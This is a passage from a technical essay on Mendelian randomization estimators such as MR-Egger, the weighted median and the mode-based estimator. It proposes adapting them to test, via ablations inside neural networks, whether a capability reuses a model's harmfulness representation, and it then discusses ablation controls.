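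Bowden and colleagues simulated 25 valid variants and a real effect in 1,000 people. The IVW method detected the effect in 98% of the datasets and MR-Egger in 35%. The intercept test is also weak when there are few variants. In another simulation, where the average direct effect was positive, the test detected this in 17% of datasets with 10 variants and 94% of datasets with 150.

A single unusually strong variant can also largely determine the slope. Burgess and Thompson give an example in which adding one such variant makes the slope negative, although every individual ratio is positive. They recommend standard regression diagnostics, such as leaving out each variant in turn.

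The MR-Egger estimate also depends on how researchers code the variants, which is a less obvious weakness. A SNP that raises the exposure by 1 per copy of one letter lowers it by 1 per copy of the other, and either coding is correct. Switching the coding reverses the signs of γ, Γ and α together. The ratio and the IVW estimate stay the same, but the point moves to the opposite side of the origin. If the weakest variant in (b) goes from (1, 1.5) to (−1, −1.5), the MR-Egger slope rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

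Making every γ positive is a convention for choosing which estimate to report, and it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is correct. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) argue in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* that InSIDE may hold for some unknown coding and fail for the conventional one. Across 48 pairs of a risk factor and a disease, the conventional coding gave 7 significant results, and the coding that happened to be in the original data files gave 17. For fasting glucose and stroke, the estimate was −0.44 with the conventional coding and +0.17 with the original coding, both with p < 0.05.

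The formulas so far also treat γ as known, when in practice researchers have to estimate it. Geneticists call the assumption that its error is negligible NOME, for NO Measurement Error. Bowden, Del Greco M and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, describe what happens when it fails. Noise spreads the points out horizontally, which flattens the line:

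expected slope ≈ β × (variance of the true γs)/(variance of the true γs + variance of the noise)

The true γs in the two datasets have a variance of 2.5. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the factor would be 2.5/2.75, and MR-Egger would estimate a true slope of 0.5 as about 0.45. The IVW estimate would shrink by only about 2%. Because the fitted line still passes through the middle of the points, a flatter slope raises the intercept. Even with no direct effects, the expected intercept would be about 0.14, so noise in the exposure estimates can be mistaken for a side route.

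To judge how serious this is, Bowden, Del Greco M and their coauthors use I², the estimated share of the variation in the measured γs that isn't noise. It equals (Q − (J − 1))/Q, where J is the number of variants and Q is Cochran's Q calculated from the γs themselves. They advise caution when I² is below 0.9. Correcting the slope by dividing it by I² proved unstable in their trials, so they prefer simulation extrapolation, in which the researcher adds more and more artificial noise to the γs, observes how the slope shrinks, and extends the trend back to zero noise.

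All of this assumes that the errors in γ and Γ are independent, as they are when the two come from different people. If researchers measure both in the same people, chance differences in confounders affect both estimates, so their errors are correlated. In *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023) explain that weak instruments then bias the estimate toward the confounded association, which can produce false positives, while in separate samples they bias it toward zero. Bowden advises against using MR-Egger in its current form on a single sample.

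### The weighted median

If more than half of the ratios equal β, apart from noise, their median does too, no matter how extreme the other ratios are. The remaining instruments can therefore be invalid in any way.

Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, proposed a weighted version so that imprecise ratios count for less. The researcher sorts the ratios from smallest to largest and scales the inverse-variance weights to add up to 1. Each ratio then gets a position on a scale from 0 to 1:

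p(j) = (sum of the weights up to and including j) − w(j)/2

The estimate is the value at position 0.5, interpolated between the two nearest ratios.

In (b) the smallest ratio, 0.7, has a weight of 25/55 and is at position 0.227. The next, 0.75, has a weight of 16/55 and is at position 0.6. Position 0.5 is 73% of the way from the first to the second, so the estimate is 0.7 + 0.73 × 0.05, or about 0.74. This is only slightly better than the IVW estimate, because every ratio is too high and the median must fall within their range.

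In (a), ratios of exactly 0.5 carry 71% of the weight, so the weighted median is 0.5. The interpolation rule can give 0.512 instead, depending on the order in which a program lists the four tied ratios. The size of the bad direct effect hardly affects the weighted median. Increasing it from 1 to 100 would raise the IVW estimate to 7.8, but a median without interpolation would still be 0.5.

The weighted median breaks down when half or more of the weight comes from invalid instruments. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* notes that this differs subtly from half of the variants being invalid, and that neither version is clearly more plausible. The difference is large in small datasets. Suppose the variant with γ = 5 in (a) also had a direct effect of 1. Three of the five variants would still be valid, and the unweighted median would still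 be 0.5. But the two invalid variants would carry 75% of the weight, and the weighted median would be about 0.7.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. If all the bad ratios are too high, the weighted median falls in the upper half of the good ones. This makes no difference with unlimited data, since the good ratios coincide, but in a real study they are spread out, so the estimate shifts toward the bad ones well before half of the weight is invalid.

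### The mode-based estimator

The most common ratio can be the right one even if most instruments are invalid. Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017) based an estimator on this idea in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*. It assumes that the most common value of the error α(j)/γ(j) is zero, which they call the ZEro Modal Pleiotropy Assumption (ZEMPA). Valid instruments therefore have to be the largest group with the same ratio, but they don't have to be a majority. In the weighted version, the valid group has to have more total weight than any other group.

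Real ratios never agree exactly because of noise, so the estimator replaces each one with a small bell curve and adds the curves up:

f(x) = sum of w(j)·exp(−½·((x − r(j))/h)²)

The estimate is the x at which f is highest. The formula for f leaves out a constant factor that doesn't affect where the peak is. The simple mode weights every variant equally, and the weighted mode uses inverse-variance weights.

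The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. Hartwig and colleagues compute a default value as

0.9 × (the smaller of the standard deviation of the ratios and 1.4826 × their median absolute deviation)/J^(1/5)

and multiply it by a tuning number φ, usually 1 or 0.5. A narrow bandwidth separates groups of ratios that lie close together but makes the estimate noisy. A wide one blends them, and as h grows, the weighted mode approaches the IVW estimate. Plotting f at several bandwidths is informative in itself. For blood urate and heart disease, the ratios turned out to have two peaks, which were clearly distinct only when φ was 0.25.

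In (a), four of the five ratios are 0.5, so the mode is 0.5. The default rule gives a bandwidth of zero because more than half of the ratios are identical, but any small bandwidth gives the same answer. In (b), no two ratios are equal, and the default bandwidth is about 0.13. The bell curves add up to a peak at about 0.74, where the ratios of the strong variants happen to lie close together.

The mode-based estimator can tolerate more invalid instruments when their ratios differ from one another. If all the invalid instruments give the same wrong ratio, the estimator fails once they make up half of the set. If they all give different ratios, two valid instruments are enough in principle, however many invalid ones there are. In an example from Hartwig and colleagues, two of eight variants are valid. The mode is right if the other six are wrong in six different ways, but wrong if three of them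 share the same error. Researchers rarely know which situation applies, so it is hard to determine how many invalid instruments a given analysis can tolerate.

### Why each method wins on one dataset

| Estimator | Dataset (a), one bad instrument | Dataset (b), constant direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| IVW | 0.573 | 0.773 |
| MR-Egger slope | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted median | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Weighted mode | 0.5 | 0.74 |
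| True β | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The median and mode use agreement between ratios. In (a) the valid variants agree, so both methods can ignore the remaining one. In (b) there are no valid variants to find. MR-Egger measures how the outcome effect grows with the exposure effect, which Burgess and Thompson compare to a dose-response relationship. A constant direct effect raises every point equally and leaves that growth unchanged, but a single bad point can distort it.

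All four estimators fail under a third pattern, the perfect confounding described in the previous section. When the direct effects are proportional to γ, every ratio is wrong by the same amount and the MR-Egger intercept is zero, so all four give the same wrong estimate.

### Simulations with a known answer

Hartwig and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 30 variants and a true effect of zero. Each dataset had 100,000 people, with half used to estimate the variants' effects on the exposure and half to estimate their effects on the outcome. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting. In one series, the invalid variants affected the outcome directly, so InSIDE held. In another, they acted through a confounder of the exposure and outcome, so InSIDE failed. The table gives the results with half of the variants invalid. A false positive is a 95% confidence interval that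 excludes zero, which should happen about 5% of the time.

| Estimator | Mean estimate, InSIDE holds | False positives | Mean estimate, InSIDE fails | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVW | 0.394 | 99.4% | 0.231 | 100% |
| MR-Egger | 0.010 | 6.1% | 0.294 | 89.3% |
| Weighted median | 0.168 | 79.6% | 0.234 | 99.8% |
| Simple mode | 0.040 | 13.0% | 0.060 | 14.1% |
| Weighted mode | 0.044 | 28.9% | 0.190 | 68.5% |

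MR-Egger goes from the best of the five to the worst when InSIDE fails, and a few invalid variants are enough to cause this. With only three of the 30 variants invalid through the confounder, its mean estimate was 0.111, compared with 0.066 for IVW.

The weighted median and weighted mode also do worse than their assumptions might suggest. A variant that acts on the confounder affects the exposure both directly and through the confounder, so the invalid variants tend to be the strong ones and get most of the weight. This is why the simple mode, normally a less precise method, performs much better than the weighted mode. The simulation's design also helps the simple mode, because the invalid variants had direct effects of random sizes and their estimates seldom agreed. Even so, with 70% of the variants invalid and InSIDE satisfied, the simple mode's mean estimate rose to 0.294, while MR-Egger's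 was 0.011.

MR-Egger's bias when InSIDE fails varies between studies. In the 2015 simulations that introduced the method, its mean estimate was about 0.02 when the true effect was zero and InSIDE failed, much closer than IVW's 0.12. In the weighted median paper, Bowden and colleagues found the opposite. With 30% of the variants invalid and 20,000 people, the mean estimate was 0.70 from MR-Egger and 0.43 from both IVW and the weighted median. The results probably differ because every variant was invalid in the 2015 simulation. Hartwig and colleagues found that variants' strength and direct effects are less correlated when nearly all variants are invalid than when a minority are. MR-Egger is therefore riskiest when a few confounded instruments sit among many good ones.

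### What happens on real data

In the simplest real case, all the methods agree. Bowden and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the effect of height on lung function (the volume of air a person can breathe out), using 180 variants in 3,631 people. The IVW estimate was 0.59 per standard deviation of height (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.67), and the MR-Egger slope was 0.60 (0.46 to 0.75). The intercept was −0.0009, with a p-value of 0.75, and Cochran's Q showed no disagreement between the variants. The result is expected, since taller people have bigger lungs, but it shows what an analysis looks like when side routes don't matter much.

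The results for blood pressure and coronary artery disease were harder to interpret. With 29 variants, the IVW estimate for systolic pressure was a 5.5% increase in the odds of disease per mmHg, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The MR-Egger estimate was 1.5%, with a p-value of 0.64, and for diastolic pressure it was slightly negative. Yet randomized trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart disease. The MR-Egger confidence intervals were wide enough to include the effect found in those trials, so the method had failed to detect a real effect rather than ruled one out. Bowden and colleagues suggest that the uneven pattern may come from how the variants were selected. Researchers had chosen them for their strong association with blood pressure in overlapping data, which tends to exaggerate the estimated effects of the weaker variants.

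The results for cholesterol are more favorable. For LDL, whose causal effect drug trials have confirmed, Hartwig and colleagues got estimates between 0.42 and 0.62 log odds of heart disease per standard deviation from all five methods. For HDL, where the trials have been disappointing, IVW gave an apparently protective −0.254. The weighted median was −0.069, MR-Egger −0.013 and the weighted mode −0.003, and none of the three differed reliably from zero. However, the unweighted median was −0.267 in the analysis by Bowden and colleagues, so a method designed to resist bad instruments can still produce an estimate close to the biased IVW one.

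### Using several methods together

*A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data* (Slob and Burgess, 2020) tested nine methods on simulated data with 10, 30 or 100 variants, of which 30%, 50% or 70% were invalid. The contamination mixture method had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and imprecision, when up to half of the variants were invalid. It relies on much the same assumption as the mode-based estimator. It treats each ratio as coming either from a narrow bell curve around β or from a wide one around zero, and finds the β that makes the observed ratios most likely.

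With 30 variants, half of them invalid and InSIDE violated, the contamination mixture method gave false positives in 9% of datasets, the mode in 17% and the weighted median in 40%. MR-PRESSO, which removes outliers and then applies IVW to the rest, gave them in 65%. With 100 variants, MR-PRESSO's rate rose to 94%, because the extra data made its biased estimate more precise without reducing the bias. MR-Egger's rate was only 9%, but this was because its estimates varied about ten times as much as those of the contamination mixture method, which made its confidence intervals so wide that they usually included zero. With 70% of the variants invalid, almost every method performed badly.

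Slob and Burgess also applied the nine methods to body mass index and coronary artery disease, using 94 variants. Eight of them found a harmful effect, with estimates from 0.38 to 0.49. The methods that identify outliers found between 2 and 45 of them, although they largely agreed on which were the most extreme. Some of the variants with the strongest links to other risk factors were flagged only by the strictest method, so a variant can evidently have several side routes without having an unusual ratio.

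Since no method is reliable everywhere, Slob and Burgess recommend combining methods that make different assumptions. They suggest the weighted median, the contamination mixture method and MR-Egger, plus an outlier method if a few points clearly stand apart. Running three outlier methods would add little, because they tend to fail together. Running every available method would also let an investigator, or a skeptical reader, pick whichever result they like. In their 2023 guidelines, Burgess and colleagues don't prescribe a fixed set of methods, but they ask researchers to specify their primary analysis and report all the analyses they perform.

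If IVW and the median find an effect and MR-Egger doesn't, the first thing to check is whether the MR-Egger interval is simply wide, as it was for blood pressure. A narrow interval around zero, together with a clearly nonzero intercept, is better evidence of a side route. Bowden suggests comparing how far the points scatter around the two lines. If they scatter nearly as much around the MR-Egger line as around the IVW line, freeing the intercept has barely improved the fit. Burgess and Thompson would also distrust an intercept larger than the observed effect of any single variant, since the average direct effect is unlikely to exceed every total effect. When IVW finds no effect, they are reluctant to accept one from MR-Egger alone, because a violation of InSIDE or one influential variant could just as easily have produced it.

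These comparisons assume that every valid instrument has the same ratio. Slob and Burgess caution that this may be false for an exposure as broad as body mass index, because different variants may change it in different ways, with different effects on the heart. Two groups of variants could then have different ratios that are both correct, and neither the median nor the mode would show this, though a plot of the ratios might. According to the 2023 guidelines, the choice of variants is therefore the most important decision in designing a study, and variants with a specific biological link to the exposure have an advantage.

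## What would stand in for genes, exposure and outcome in a neural network?

In a neural network, an intervention such as ablating one attention head could replace the gene variant. The readout of a representation would be the exposure, and the score on a capability test would be the outcome. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied MR-Egger, the weighted median or the mode-based estimator to interventions inside a model. The analogy is therefore a proposal, and some parts fit better than others.

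Suppose again that a researcher wants to know whether reading comprehension uses a model's harmfulness representation. The researcher runs reading passages through the intact model and through the model with intervention j in place, and computes

γ(j) = average readout of the intact model − average readout with intervention j

Γ(j) = score of the intact model − score with intervention j

Both are falls, so most of the numbers are positive. The equation Γ(j) = β·γ(j) + α(j) then has these meanings:

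| Symbol or term | In genetics | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | A person | A prompt |
| Instrument j | A gene variant | An intervention, such as ablating a head |
| γ(j) | Effect on the exposure | Fall in the harmfulness readout |
| Γ(j) | Effect on the outcome | Fall in the reading score |
| β | Causal effect of the exposure | Strength of reuse, in points of score per unit of readout |
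| α(j) | Horizontal pleiotropy | Co-location, damage, or an earlier shared representation |

The readout has to lie between the interventions and the answer. In a 32-layer model, the researcher might intervene in the first 15 layers, take the readout at layer 16 and let the remaining layers produce the answer. Later layers can't affect earlier ones, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that a token can't affect the tokens before it. So the answer can't change the readout, which rules out reverse causation. Reverse causation could return if the researcher averaged the readout over text that the model had written, because each new token becomes input for the next.

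### The experimenter controls the assignment but not the route

Geneticists have to argue that inheritance works like random assignment, but a researcher with access to a model's activations can choose which head to ablate and run the same passage with and without the ablation. The passage's length, topic and difficulty are identical in both runs, so they can't explain a difference between the results. Even a randomized trial doesn't match its groups this closely, since they resemble each other only on average.

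But controlling the assignment doesn't show how it causes the effect. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) describes studies that use random assignment as the instrument, including research on military service and lifetime earnings. Draft lottery numbers are random, but a man with an unlucky number might stay in college to avoid service, and the extra schooling would also affect his earnings. Similarly, a researcher can be sure that an ablation lowered the reading score, but not that it did so through harmfulness.

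The obvious alternative is to remove the harmfulness direction at the readout. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions, which take full control of a variable, from soft ones, which shift it but leave its other causes in place. Ablating an upstream head is a soft intervention. Eberhardt observes in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables* that traditional experiments favor full control because it cuts the variable off from possible confounders.

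The researcher should run the hard intervention, but it is only one intervention, with one unknown α, and like any ablation it can cause interference and damage. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also argues that successful steering identifies a way to control a behavior, which doesn't establish that the model's own computation uses the steered direction as a variable. Upstream interventions instead change the readout through the network's own later layers, and different ones should have different side effects.

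A network also allows an experiment that human genetics doesn't. The researcher can ablate an upstream head, restore the layer-16 readout to its normal value for that passage, and let the model finish. If the restoration works perfectly, the remaining loss is α(j). Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compare letting a downstream site recompute with holding it fixed, which parallels the difference between a total effect and a controlled direct effect in causal inference. (*The Hydra Effect* uses "direct effect" more narrowly, for what travels straight from a component to the output. α also includes routes through other components, as long as they bypass the readout.)

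Restoration may cause damage of its own, because it combines a normal readout with an otherwise ablated network. Also, if the readout captures only half of the harmfulness representation, restoring it leaves the other half missing, and the resulting loss is included in α. Restoration is therefore a useful check on the estimators, but it can't simply replace them.

### What each assumption would require

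Relevance requires that the intervention change the readout. The researcher has to measure this effect, because a feature's activity is a poor guide to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the SAE feature most associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Across four model-SAE pairs, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 17–35% of cases. A prediction from the model's gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt, was right in 91–97%. Gradients could therefore narrow down thousands of candidate instruments before the researcher runs any ablations.

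A change in behavior doesn't establish relevance either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering with direct edits to a subspace that holds an intermediate result. Steering produced the intended next step on 64.3% of held-out examples, and direct editing reached 80% agreement on one step. But the steering update was 2.19 times as large and lay mostly outside the subspace. An intervention that reduces refusals may likewise have little effect on the harmfulness readout.

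The exclusion restriction is the most demanding assumption. Every later component can use an early head's output, so few upstream ablations will affect reading through harmfulness alone. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a related assumption behind activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. This assumption, which they call pathway exclusivity, is that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They report the same for a sample of 30, but the coders for that sample worked from titles and abstracts, so the result provides little evidence about the full papers.

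The estimators relax the exclusion restriction in different ways, some more believable for a network than others. The weighted median and the mode could work if few ablations cause damage, but not if every ablation causes a little. Kang and colleagues describe a partial check. If most instruments are valid, more than half of them should fall in one cluster of matching ratios. MR-Egger can work even if every ablation causes damage, unless the damage grows with the effect on the readout.

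All of these methods also assume a single β. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effects of steering vary between inputs and can even be the opposite of what was intended. An average over passages may still be informative, but it can hide the fact that a representation helps with crime stories and hinders with recipes.

A β that differs between instruments is more serious. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses total cholesterol as an example of an ambiguous exposure, since its effect on heart disease depends on how one changes it. A harmfulness readout might similarly combine violence, fraud and poisoning. Ablating a feature for violence could then impair the reading of war stories while ablating one for fraud did not, even if neither feature had a side route. *Leverage Mendelian Randomization to Learn Meaningful Representations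 (LMR×2)* (Zhao, 2021) calls this mechanistic heterogeneity and fits a model with two groups of variants, each with its own ratio, to data on body mass index and diabetes. In a network, a narrower readout for each kind of harm would be a more direct remedy.

The equation also adds the effects, which is valid only if a given change in the readout matters equally whether or not an upstream head is missing. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one site at a time generally can't test this. They propose measuring all four combinations of a normal or changed upstream component with a normal or replaced downstream one. They tried this on a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With the output of the downstream head fixed, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size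 in the median run. The change also met their criteria for being small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts. This is encouraging for simple addition, but the test covered one connection in a small model, and they consider the result exploratory.

### Where many instruments could come from

Distinct interventions are difficult to find, even though a small model has many components to ablate. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and nearly 37,000 MLP neurons, and training an SAE on a layer adds thousands of features.

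Six doses of the same ablation do not provide six independent instruments. If removing half of a direction halves the effect on both the readout and an unrelated feature, every dose gives the same wrong ratio, and no estimator can distinguish the result from reuse. Ablating the same direction at layers 5, 6 and 7 has much the same problem, because what one layer adds to the residual stream is usually still there in the next.

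Separately trained SAEs look more promising because each divides the activations into features differently, but they may learn many of the same features. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model, so the two still overlapped considerably. Using two nearly parallel features would count the same evidence twice, as with neighboring gene variants that people inherit together. The researcher can compare the feature directions and keep one from each group of near-duplicates.

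Mixing kinds of intervention would help more, for example by including a few attention heads, some neurons, and SAE features from several layers in the set. If a neuron and a head reach the harmfulness readout by separate computations and still have the same ratio, co-location is a less likely explanation than it would be for two neurons in the same block. The neuron and head could still share an earlier representation, so the set should include some interventions as close to the readout as possible.

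### Three sets of prompts

With fixed settings, a model gives the same response to a given passage every time, so the estimates of γ and Γ are uncertain only because the passages are a sample from all the passages the researcher cares about. If the sample happens to contain many crime stories, an ablation may cause an unusually large fall in both the readout and the score. The errors in the two estimates are therefore correlated when the researcher uses the same passages for both. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes the same problem in genetic studies that share participants.

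Weak instruments would then pull the estimate toward the correlation between a passage's harmfulness readout and whether the model answers correctly. That correlation might exist only because violent passages tend to come from difficult novels. Estimating γ and Γ on separate passages avoids this bias. Partial overlap is still risky because, as Burgess, Davies and Thompson (2016) warn in *Bias due to participant overlap in two‐sample Mendelian randomization*, the direction and extent of the bias are then uncertain.

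Choosing the instruments requires a third set of passages. If the researcher tests all 144 heads and keeps the ten that lower the readout most, some will be selected partly by chance. Their measured γs will be too large on those passages, so β will be too small. *Causal inference on neuroimaging data with Mendelian randomisation* recommends separate data for selection, exposure and outcome, but describes such designs as the exception in genetics. They need far more participants, whereas extra prompts require only computing time. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure the effects of intervening on them.

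All three sets should contain the same kind of text, preferably from a random split of the reading passages. Measuring γ on harmful requests, where the readout is strongest, could make β too small. An ablation that lowers the readout by 3 units there might lower it by only 0.2 on ordinary stories, where there is little to remove. If the ablation lowered the reading score by 0.4 points through its effect on harmfulness, the correct β would be 0.4/0.2 = 2, but dividing by 3 would give 0.13.

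### Setting the scale

A dot product with a direction has no natural unit, and its typical size varies between layers and models. The simplest fix is to divide the readout by its standard deviation across unmodified reading passages, so that β becomes the score lost per standard deviation. This also makes it easier to notice when an intervention has gone too far, because a fall of 3 standard deviations takes the readout outside the range of most natural passages.

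A calibrated readout would be even better. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, built one for verb bias, the degree to which a verb favors "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". They measured each verb's bias on a scale from 0 to 1, fitted a regression that predicted it from steering vectors, and edited the vectors to have chosen bias values. Replacing each value b with 1 − b reversed the relationship between verb bias and the model's later sentence choices, and giving every verb the same extreme value flattened it. A harmfulness readout could be calibrated similarly if people rated how harmful the events in each passage were. Zhou and colleagues also found an error signal in the vectors that they could read and edit but that the model didn't normally use to produce its output, so a readout can be accurate even when β is zero.

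The outcome needs a scale with enough room to fall. On four-choice questions, a score of 80% can fall by only about 55 points before it reaches chance. Suppose reuse lowers the score by 40 points for each unit the readout falls, and six ablations lower the readout by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 units. The score would fall by 20 points in the first ablation, 40 in the second and 55 in each of the other four. MR-Egger would give a slope of 12.6 and an intercept of 24.7, so real reuse would look mostly like fixed damage. The log-probability of the correct answer, which Guo and colleagues standardize within each task, has no such floor.

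Finally, the estimators need standard errors. If an ablation makes 60 of 1,000 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, the score falls by 4 points with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Only the answers that change contribute, which is an advantage of running each question with and without the ablation. The same fragile questions may fail under every ablation, which would make the errors in the different Γs correlated. Resampling whole questions, with their results for all the ablations, accounts for this.

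### Six invented ablations

In the invented example below, a researcher ablates six upstream components. The last three columns show how many points the reading score falls in three situations. Each fall has a standard error of 1 point, but the example leaves out the noise.

| Ablation | γ | Γ, reuse | Γ, fixed damage | Γ, co-location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
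| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Under reuse, each unit of readout is worth 2 points. Under fixed damage, reading doesn't use harmfulness, but any ablation lowers the score by 3 points. Under co-location, reading doesn't use harmfulness either, but ablation 4 removes a neuron that also marks reported speech.

| Estimate | Reuse | Fixed damage | Co-location |
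|---|---|---|---|
| IVW | 2 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| MR-Egger slope | 2 | 0 | 0.34 |
| MR-Egger intercept | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Weighted median | 2 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Weighted mode | 2 | 1.21 | 0 |
| True β | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The IVW estimate under fixed damage is 3 × 10.5/22.75, or 1.38, with a standard error of 0.21. A researcher who relied on it would report strong evidence of reuse where there is none. The median and mode estimates are also wrong, because the ratios range from 1 to 6 and the true effect is zero. MR-Egger correctly fits a horizontal line at a height of 3. Cochran's Q, which tests whether the ratios disagree, does not detect the problem. It is 10.4, just below the 11.1 needed for significance at the 5% level with six instruments.

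Co-location has the opposite pattern, with five ratios at zero and one at 3. The outlier doesn't affect the median and mode, but IVW and MR-Egger count part of it as reuse. Ablation 4 contributes 24.5 of the total Q of 29.7, so the researcher would know which component to examine.

Real ablations might well combine all three. Adding the columns gives falls of 4, 5, 6, 13, 8 and 9 points. The true β is 2, while the IVW estimate is 3.91, the weighted median 3.18 and the MR-Egger slope 2.34. MR-Egger comes closest because the fixed damage is the larger problem here and the neuron with two functions happens to be only slightly stronger than the average instrument.

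### Ablations that raise the readout

Some ablations will raise the harmfulness readout, for example by removing a head that normally suppresses it. MR-Egger's usual convention would then flip their signs to make every γ positive. According to *The INSIDE assumption under all positive coding* (2026), the direct effects after this flip must be unrelated to the absolute size of γ, where a direct effect is positive if it raises the variant's ratio and negative if it lowers it.

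But an ablation, unlike a gene variant, has a natural reference, the intact model, so the researcher doesn't need to flip any signs. Damage lowers the score whether the readout rises or falls. Suppose ablations 2, 4 and 6 raise the readout by 1, 2 and 3 units instead of lowering it, and every ablation still lowers the score by 3 points. With the original signs, all six points lie at a height of 3, and a regression with an intercept correctly gives a slope of 0 and an intercept of 3. If the researcher follows the genetic convention, three of the points move to −3, the slope becomes −1.03 and the intercept becomes 1.8.

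Using ablations in both directions also spreads out the γs, which reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.48 to 0.21. It also stops the damage from resembling reuse, as the IVW estimate falls from 1.38 to −0.20 and Q rises from 10.4 to 53. This assumes that β is the same in both directions, which may not be true.

### Related methods

*Deep mendelian randomization* (Malina, Cizin and Knowles, 2022) has the closest name to this proposal of any published method, so the two are easy to confuse. It studies models that predict which proteins will bind to a DNA sequence. The instruments are changes to single letters of the input, the exposure is the predicted binding of one protein, and the outcome is the predicted binding of another. It analyzes these with a version of MR-Egger. Because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, the method doesn't examine internal representations.

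Other researchers have used instrumental variables closer to a network's internals, but for different problems. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) applies instrumental-variable regression to intermediate features to find what makes image classifiers vulnerable to tiny, deliberate changes in a picture. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) uses two-stage regression to remove confounding from explanations based on human concepts. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, treats a coordinate in activation space as the exposure, but statistically adjusts for the rest of the activation instead of using instruments.

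*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the closest work in purpose, proposes comparing two statistical models of the same experiments. The first explains the observed changes by context and the general effects of disturbing a network, and the second adds an effect specific to the targeted representation. This comparison could separate targeted effects from nonspecific damage without MR-Egger's assumption about side effects, but it needs data from matched control interventions. A specific effect could still come from co-location, and comparing several instruments would help address that.

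## Which controls show that an ablation did more than damage the network?

The basic control for nonspecific damage is to disturb the network equally somewhere else and compare the losses. Deciding what counts as an equal disturbance is difficult. Ablating five random neurons may change the residual stream far less than ablating the five a researcher targeted, and a random change may do less harm than an equally large change along a direction the network uses. The result also depends on what replaces the ablated activations.

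### What replaces the missing activation

A transformer can't run with a missing activation, so the researcher has to supply another value, which later layers use as they would any other. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model would have used, while spoofing inserts false information. The new value may belong to a different prompt, or it may conflict with everything else the model has computed, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

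Spoofing can harm performance on a task that never used the component. Suppose an attention head marks quoted speech and has a constant output on any text without quotations. When the model reads a recipe with no quotations, the head carries no information about the recipe, but replacing its output with an unfamiliar value could still disrupt the later layers.

The common types of ablation differ in the value they insert. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a single scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives a dose of

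λ = 2·(v − m)/(a − a′), where m is the midpoint (a + a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 replaces the activation with the partner's. In the invented example below, the neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and half the statements are true.

| Ablation | Value inserted | In the example | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
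|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | Average over a set of prompts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | Value on another prompt, chosen at random | 6 or 2 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Counterfactual | Value on the partner prompt | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal | Constant that changes the model's predictions least | perhaps 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Zero ablation pushes the network toward "false" here, because zero is a stronger sign of falsehood than any value a false statement produces. It therefore strengthens the correct answer on false statements and weakens it on true ones. Resampling always inserts a natural value, but half of the time that value is wrong for the prompt.

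Li and Janson measured the effect of spoofing in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Kadu and colleagues. They ablated each attention head and MLP block in several ways and measured the loss as the change in the model's predictions. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. All four methods delete everything the component carried about the prompt, so the loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. For a typical component, spoofing therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation.

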